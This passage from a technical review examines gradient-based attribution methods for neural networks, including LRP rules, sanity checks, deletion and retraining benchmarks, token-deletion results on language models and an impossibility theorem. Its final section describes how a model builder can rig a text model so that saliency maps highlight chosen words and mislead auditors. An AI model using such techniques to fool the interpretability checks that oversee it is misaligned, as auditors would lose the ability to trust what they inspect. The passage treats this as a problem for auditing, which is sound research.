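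The small network shows a slight version of this. Zheng and colleagues measure alignment by the cosine between the map and the input, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. At (2, 1), the cosine is 0.61 for the gradient of zA and 0.80 for guided backpropagation.

A sharp outline in such a map may therefore come from the photograph rather than from what the classifier learned. Zheng and colleagues reply that the maps are still useful if read as the part of the input that the active units pass on, rather than as a score for each pixel. They suggest feeding a map back into the model to see how that information affects the prediction. This is a reasonable use, but it gives up the original claim that brighter pixels mattered more.

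### Rules that lose the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) identified a different problem with the z⁺ rule, which multiplies relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares at each layer. In the first layer of the small network at (2, 1), a1's relevance is split equally between x1 and x2, and all of a2's goes to x1. So x1 gets at least half of any positive relevance, whatever the later layers compute. Its share is 50% for zA and 62.5% for zB. With gradient times input, its share is 2/7 for zA and 4/5 for zB.

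Each further layer mixes the possible results again and narrows their range. Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, provided that the matrices converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The last layers, including the one that determines which class the network predicts, can then change only the scale or overall sign of the map, and most software rescales maps before displaying them.

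Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the convergence is only partial, and it is slower in convolutional layers than in dense ones. It was still strong in practice. Sixt and colleagues used the z⁺ rule to explain two VGG-16 logits, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", for the same picture. After they scaled both attribution maps to the range 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference was 0.000371.

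| Rule | Loses the later layers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop | yes, by the theorem | only non-negative shares |
| LRP with positive shares weighted 2 and negative ones −1 | yes, in experiments | positive shares dominate |
| Guided backpropagation | yes, in experiments | drops negative derivatives, so the theorem does not apply |
| Basic LRP rule | no | equals gradient times input in ReLU networks |
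| DeepLIFT | no | positive and negative relevance mix |

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back differences from a reference input instead of derivatives. It keeps positive and negative relevance separate, but a negative weight can turn one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that conversion, DeepLIFT converged too. Keeping the negative terms protects a rule from this convergence but also brings back the noise that the z⁺ rule was meant to remove.

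The theorem doesn't cover AttnLRP as applied to language models, where it uses the basic, signed rule in weight layers. For image transformers, Achtibat and colleagues switch to the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. This reduced noise and improved their scores considerably, but a large γ moves the method towards the rules that fail. Checking that the map changes with the chosen class is a simple precaution.

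Much of the evidence against these rules comes from randomising a network's weights and checking whether the attribution map changes. According to Zheng and colleagues, Binder and others replied that randomising the later layers tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so large activations still contribute strongly. This objection weakens the test but not Sixt and colleagues' proof, which does not rely on randomised weights.

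### Derivatives of a different function

A backward pass with stop-gradients still computes exact derivatives, but of a substitute function that matches the network at one input. With AttnLRP, for example, a product a·b behaves like

½·a·b₀ + ½·a₀·b

where a₀ and b₀ are constants, equal to the two factors' values in this forward pass. If a is 2 and b is 3, the product is 6 and each factor gets 3. Setting a to zero lowers the substitute by 3, while the real product falls by 6. The score of 3 is a way of dividing credit, and it doesn't predict what would happen without a.

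Guided backpropagation also computes gradients of substitute functions, but the substitution depends on which output is being explained. Its result for zA, (2, 4), is the gradient with h2 held constant, while its result for zB is the gradient with nothing held constant. Scores for different classes therefore describe different functions, which makes them hard to compare.

Equal halves are a defensible way to divide a product. Achtibat and colleagues point out that they equal the Shapley values with a baseline of zero, the same average over orders as in the Shapley–Shubik method. But the rule applies to one multiplication at a time, so the result can depend on how the program groups them. You and colleagues give the example 2·3·4 = 24:

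| Grouping | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2·3)·4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2·(3·4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The function and its true gradients are unchanged, so the rule violates implementation invariance. Shapley values for the whole product would be 8 each. You et al. found the same effect in small image classifiers with linear attention, which has no softmax and lets a program multiply queries, keys and values in either order. Ordinary attention applies a softmax between the two multiplications, which fixes their order, so this exact ambiguity does not arise.

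When relevance is conserved, the scores are in the units of the output number and can be read as shares of it. However, AttnLRP doesn't strictly conserve relevance because biases and softmax steps change the total, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. A logit's zero point is also arbitrary, which makes the amount being divided arbitrary too. Tan and colleagues avoid this arbitrariness by explaining the difference between two logits, as do Arras and colleagues.

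Sarpong and Commey count the conservation rule among the choices that define an attribution, and argue that studies should report it. For AttnLRP, that means stating how the code divides products, what it holds constant and whether it uses the γ-rule, because any of these can change the ranking. To test an implementation of basic LRP or CP-LRP, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the model's biases to zero and checking that the scores add up to the logit. This confirms that the code follows the rule, but checking whether the rule suits the model requires comparing the scores with what the model does when its inputs change.

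## Tests of whether gradient attributions are faithful

An attribution is faithful to the degree that its scores match what the network does when its inputs change. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is agreement with human intuition. If an image classifier has learned to recognise ships by the water around them, a map that highlights the water is faithful, even though it looks wrong to a person. Someone checking the model for mistakes would be wrongly reassured by a map that outlined the ship instead.

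Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because it only takes human labels, and many tests mix the two. Arras and colleagues' grammar test, for example, measures faithfulness only if the model chose the verb because of the subject. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, argue that a plausible heatmap is not enough, and that a test of faithfulness has to alter the image and measure the model's response.

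### Replacing the trained weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the minimal requirement that a saliency map must depend on what the network learned if it is to help anyone debug the network. They had noticed that some maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use the network.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The main one replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and after each step compares a new attribution map for the same image with the original map. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

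| Method | Random weights, from the output layer down | Training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| GradCAM | map changes | map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | signs change, picture looks similar | signs change, digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | no change | some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |

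GradCAM computes a coarse map from the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the output of guided backpropagation. Like guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM produced maps that did not change when the model's weights were randomized.

The third row depends on how one compares the maps. Suppose randomisation changes the small network's two weights leading to zA from 2 and −1 to −1 and 2. The gradient at (2, 1) then changes from (1, 5) to (1, −4). x2 still ranks first by absolute value, but drops from first to last when signs are included. Something similar happened with Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on ImageNet. The signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several more blocks were randomised.

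The outline remains visible because both methods multiply gradients by the input, or by its difference from a baseline. A black pixel then gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background shows up in any map these methods produce. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation even when the network was trained on random labels.

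Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the task could be responsible for these results. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so the correct map for a trained network and the map for a random one might both highlight it. They therefore designed tasks in which they knew what a correct map should show:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
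- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes.

On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave maps that differed from those of a random network. In the tasks with two objects, both also highlighted the relevant object. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to show which of the two methods is better.

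Their evidence is a set of example maps that they compared by eye. Their argument also has a gap, because the trained and random networks differ in every layer, so a map that reflected only the early layers would pass the test. Replacing weights from the output down leaves the early layers intact at first, and this did not change the guided backpropagation maps. That result agrees with Sixt and colleagues' finding that several altered backward rules lose the information in the later layers.

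Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) criticised the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Large activations keep their influence when the later layers become random, so even a faithful map should change only partly. But a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because each new noise map is uncorrelated with the last. They also found that the test ranks methods differently from tests that change the input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes a similar mismatch for guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation test but did well on other measures.

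The noise objection weakens some later work that relies on the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the outline of a digit disappears when the network is trained on randomised data. This lowers the correlation whether or not the remaining scores are right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses a low correlation after randomisation as evidence that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but a low correlation shows only that the map depends on the weights.

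*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) was more informative because it also measured other properties during randomisation. It left out the multiplication by the input, and the maps from every method that kept the ordinary backward pass then changed when the weights were randomised. Infidelity, a measure of how badly the scores predict changes in the output, rose markedly once two or three layers were random. But the maps stayed about as stable under small changes to the input as before, so stability is poor evidence that a map reflects anything the network learned.

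### Deleting inputs

A deletion test compares the scores with the network's behavior by removing the highest-scoring inputs first and recording how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the highest-scoring parts first, so the output should rise quickly if the scores are faithful. For text, researchers often call the corresponding measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

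At (2, 1), the small network gives class A a log-probability of −0.31. Setting x2 to 0 lowers this by 2.74, while setting x1 to 0 doesn't change it. A method that ranks x2 first, such as the gradient of zA, therefore scores better than one that ranks x1 first.

Removing an input means replacing it with another value, and the result depends on that value. If x2 is replaced with 3 instead of 0, the log-probability rises by 0.31. The ranking that did well with zeros now appears to be wrong about x2, because x2 seems to have counted against class A.

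Deleting pixels also makes the input unnatural. A classifier trained without photographs containing grey squares may lose confidence because the image is unfamiliar, even if the squares cover nothing relevant to the classification. An attribution method could then score well by choosing pixels whose removal creates misleading edges. The test can't separate this effect from the loss of useful information.

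Some methods have an advantage because they directly optimize the quantity that the test measures. Gu and colleagues describe a greedy search that divides an image into 64 regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises the model's score most, using up to 2,080 forward passes. This search naturally does well on insertion tests. Their own method looks for a fixed-size set of regions instead. Masks found this way corrected 94% of a set of hallucinated answers for one model that answers questions about images, and 96% for another. That is good evidence that the regions matter when masked, but it doesn't remove the doubt about unnatural inputs.

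### Retraining after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to remove that doubt in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, their unusual appearance should no longer cause errors. If its accuracy is still much lower than the original network's, the replaced pixels must have carried useful information.

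In the control experiment, a network retrained on ImageNet photographs with a random 90% of their pixels replaced still reached an accuracy of about 64%, compared with about 77% on intact images. Most pixels are redundant, so the accuracy of a network trained only on intact images collapses on such photographs largely because they differ from its training data.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and sometimes did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. Two of its variants did much better than random. One squares the gradients from noisy copies of the input before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Both discard the sign, so positive and negative gradients can't cancel.

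This result is severe, but it reflects the information in the pixels more than the original network's use of them. Suppose a network relies on one of two identical inputs. A faithful method ranks that input first, but after its deletion the new network learns to use the other one, so accuracy doesn't fall and the method appears to have failed. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a method outlines every bird precisely, the new network can recognise birds by their grey silhouettes. Retraining a large language model for every method and deletion rate would also take too much computation in most cases.

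Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested attributions by giving the scores to a new model instead of deleting inputs. They took attributions from trained translation models, the teachers, and added them to the attention of a smaller student model as it learned to translate German, French or Arabic into English. If a method captures how the teacher links a source sentence to its translation, its scores should help the student. The teacher's attention weights and two other methods helped most. One of those two methods multiplied gradients by activations at an inner layer. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave smaller, less consistent improvements.

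The design probably favours attention, since the scores enter the student through its attention layers. In a follow-up experiment, a separate transformer learned to reproduce each method's scores. Methods whose highest scores were easier to reproduce helped the student more, and attention's were the easiest. The ranking may therefore reflect how readily a transformer can use the scores rather than how faithful they are.

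### Zeroing tokens in six language models

Liu and colleagues report the most detailed deletion results for gradients on current language models. They tested their Jacobian Scopes on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. IWSLT2017 contains German sentences from talks and their English translations, and the model had to predict the last word of the translation.

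For each passage, they replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens with zeros. In a text of 80 tokens, that means 4, 8 and 16 tokens. At each rate, they recorded the change Δ in the correct word's log-probability and combined the three numbers into an area:

score = ½ · 0.05 · (Δ5 + Δ10) + ½ · 0.10 · (Δ10 + Δ20)

A more negative score is better, because it means that removing the chosen tokens hurt the prediction more. The 10% rate counts three times as much as the 5% rate and one and a half times as much as the 20% rate. The results for LLaMA-3.2 3B were:

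| Method | LAMBADA | IWSLT2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.69 | −0.61 |
| Gradient times input | −1.12 | −0.77 |
| Semantic Scope (length of the correct word's logit gradient) | −1.16 | −0.78 |
| Temperature Scope (confidence) | −1.17 | −0.76 |
| Fisher Scope (whole distribution) | −1.17 | −0.80 |

The paper also calls these numbers averages, which makes their size hard to interpret but doesn't affect the ranking. If −1.17 is an average change in log-probability, the correct word kept about 31% of its probability. If it is the area in the formula, the average change was −7.8, and the probability fell by a factor of more than 2,000.

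On both readings, the tokens selected using gradients mattered far more than random ones, and this held for the norm of the plain gradient on all six models. The new variants improved on the older methods by much less. With LLaMA-3.2 3B on LAMBADA, gradient times input beat random choice by 0.89, and Fisher Scope beat gradient times input by 0.055.

Liu and colleagues compared the best Scope with the best older method for each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The Scope won significantly in ten, Integrated Gradients won one, and one was inconclusive. The Scopes had a slight advantage because Liu and colleagues picked the best methods on the same passages they used to test the difference, and they had three Scopes to choose from but only two older gradient methods.

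Fisher and Temperature Scope did well even though they aren't given the correct word and the test measures only that word's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the tokens that shift the whole distribution are the ones its likely words depend on.

Random deletion is also an easy baseline to beat. The words just before a prediction usually matter for grammar whatever the passage is about, so a rule that always deleted the last few tokens might also do well. This could help explain why, on LLaMA-3.2 1B, gradient length did little better than random scores in Arras and colleagues' grammar test but clearly beat random choice in the deletion test (−1.30 compared with −0.26 on LAMBADA). Gradient length may identify the tokens that the model needs for any sensible continuation but often miss the one that decides between two similar words.

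Integrated Gradients probably did badly because of the path along which it averages gradients. Liu and colleagues plotted these gradients and found that those near the all-zero baseline were large and concentrated on the first few tokens. Language models tend to attend heavily to the start of a text regardless of its content, a pattern known as an attention sink. The gradients near the baseline dominated the average and obscured the word "Columbia", which had stood out in the plain gradient.

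The benchmark tests a nonstandard form of Integrated Gradients. It scores each token by the length of its attribution vector instead of the sum of the vector's entries, which removes the sign and breaks completeness. The 20 points on the path may also be too few to approximate the integral well where the gradients are large.

To check whether the results depended on using zeros, Liu and colleagues repeated the benchmark with the embedding of a padding token as the replacement. A Scope then had the best score, or tied for it, in all 12 combinations. But the size of the differences sometimes changed completely:

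| Model and dataset | Replacement | Random | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | Best Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | zeros | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 |
| | padding | −0.34 | −0.77 | −1.32 | −1.37 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | zeros | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.67 |
| | padding | −0.63 | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 | zeros | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.20 |
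| | padding | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.48 |

On the LLaMA model, the choice of replacement barely affects the comparison. On Gemma-3 1B, Integrated Gradients is far behind the other methods when the replacement is zeros, but level with them when it is padding. The last two rows show the one combination that Integrated Gradients won, and its lead also disappears with padding. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's mixture of local and global attention may explain that win. The padding results suggest that the zeros are at least part of the reason, since Integrated Gradients also uses the zero vector as its baseline.

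### A harsher verdict on Integrated Gradients

In the deletion benchmark, Integrated Gradients beat random choice in every combination. The test in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that combines part of a story with a few sentences of science seems to condemn it outright:

| Model | Integrated Gradients | HETA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | −0.34 | 4.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.28 | 5.10 |
| Phi-3 | −0.41 | 4.25 |
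| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.31 | 4.65 |

The HETA paper defines its score as the share of attribution on the relevant science words minus the share on the story. HETA's reported scores are higher than this definition allows. The scores for Integrated Gradients are possible, but a score below zero doesn't mean the method did worse than chance.

Suppose the story has 60 tokens and the science passage has 40, of which 5 are relevant. A method that gives all 100 tokens the same score puts 5% of the attribution on the relevant tokens and 60% on the story, so it scores −0.55. A score of −0.34 would then be better than scoring every token equally. The published comparison has no random or uniform baseline, so it does not show how Integrated Gradients compares with chance.

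The labels are another reason for the difference. Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, marked the tokens needed to answer each question, and the test uses the tokens that both marked. On a sample of 200 passages, 93% of these tokens agreed with labels by human experts. That is good evidence that a reader would need these tokens, but the tested model might not, so the test measures plausibility as much as faithfulness. For example, one question is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. A large language model may well know the answer without the passage, and then a faithful attribution would give the passage little credit.

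The gap is small when the same paper measures the effect of deletion, with Integrated Gradients scoring 0.52 and HETA 0.60 on GPT-J. Another experiment, more informative about plain gradients, replaced what each token passes on to the predicted position with values from another run and measured the drop in the correct word's log-probability. The rank correlation between this drop and the tokens' gradients was 0.41 on GPT-J and 0.40 on Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.78 and 0.75 for HETA. About 35% of the ten tokens with the highest gradient scores had almost no effect. These gradients contain information about the model, but a reader who trusts each highlighted token will often be wrong.

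### The impossibility theorem

All of these results depend on the choice of networks and data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a limit that no better benchmark could remove. Their theorem says that certain methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model. It has four premises:

| Premise | Requirement | Outside the theorem |
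|---|---|---|
| Method | the scores are complete and linear, as with Integrated Gradients and SHAP | the plain gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Models | the function can bend near the input without changing its value there or its average over the baselines | linear models |
| Question | it concerns how the output responds when a feature changes near the input | how the output at the input differs from the baseline |
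| Evidence | the user decides from the scores alone | running the model again |

SHAP estimates Shapley values. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both score a feature as its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the baselines. The score doesn't depend on anything else about the function, including which way it slopes at the input.

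The requirement for the models sounds technical, but a few straight pieces are enough, and ReLU networks can produce them easily. Take these two functions of one input, with a baseline of 0:

f(t) = ReLU(t)

g(t) = 3·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 1)

Both functions equal 0 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 2, so by completeness both scores are 2. But at t = 2, f is rising with a slope of 1, while g, which peaked at t = 1, is falling with a slope of −1. The score alone therefore doesn't determine whether raising t will raise the output.

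Suppose that a user follows some rule, possibly a random one, for predicting from the scores whether the output will rise. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the output will rise, and its specificity is the probability of answering no when it won't, each taken for the model that makes it lowest. A user who ignores the scores and answers yes with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1. A rule is therefore no better than random guessing if its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 or less.

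Since f and g have the same score, any rule based on the score returns yes with the same probability q for both. It is therefore right about f with probability q and about g with probability 1 − q, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument to models with many features and to practical questions, such as whether a model relies on a spurious feature or which change would get a rejected applicant accepted.

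The theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't rule out that Integrated Gradients is useful for typical trained networks, whose functions may rarely bend as g does, but whether a particular network is well behaved can't be determined from the scores alone. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is broader than the theorem, which covers only methods that are both complete and linear.

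The theorem does not apply to linear models because each feature's attribution score is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline. If that distance isn't zero, dividing the score by it gives the weight, which determines how the output responds to any change in that feature. For non-linear models, the plain gradient distinguishes f from g, since it is 1 for one and −1 for the other. But it is reliable only for very small changes, because the function may bend again just beyond the input.

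Running the model again at t = 2.1 also answers the question, since f is 2.1 there and g is 1.9. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly at the relevant inputs, which can work better than a more complicated attribution method. The number of runs needed depends on how many features may change together and how sharply the function can bend between the tested points.

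### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often attribution methods contradict each other. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. The team also asked practitioners how they deal with such conflicts, and many had no principled way to choose and relied on habit or a favourite method.

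Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. For zA at (2, 1), the gradient (1, 5) ranks x2 first, while Integrated Gradients from the baseline (0, 1) gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of 0. Both results are exact, but the gradient measures local sensitivity, while Integrated Gradients attributes the change in output from the baseline. Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness, since two methods that multiply by the input can produce the same misleading outline. When rankings conflict, changing the disputed inputs and running the model again gives better evidence than counting how many methods agree.

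A model's builder can also make gradients misleading on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a text model with a second network that hardly affects the predictions but has very large gradients on words the builder chooses. The combined model's saliency maps highlight those words. This manipulation affects the maps for all kinds of texts, unlike the attacks that alter an input.

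The sine ripple from the discussion of logits has the same effect on the small network. It barely changes zA at (2, 1) but moves the gradient there from (1, 5) to about (9.1, 5), so x1 now ranks first. A finite-difference check with a small enough step would still pass.

A deletion test would reveal the problem, because setting x1 to 0 still lowers zA by about 3 and setting x2 to 0 still lowers it by about 5. Someone who has only a saliency map cannot run this test, so an auditor who suspects manipulation needs to be able to run the model on altered inputs.
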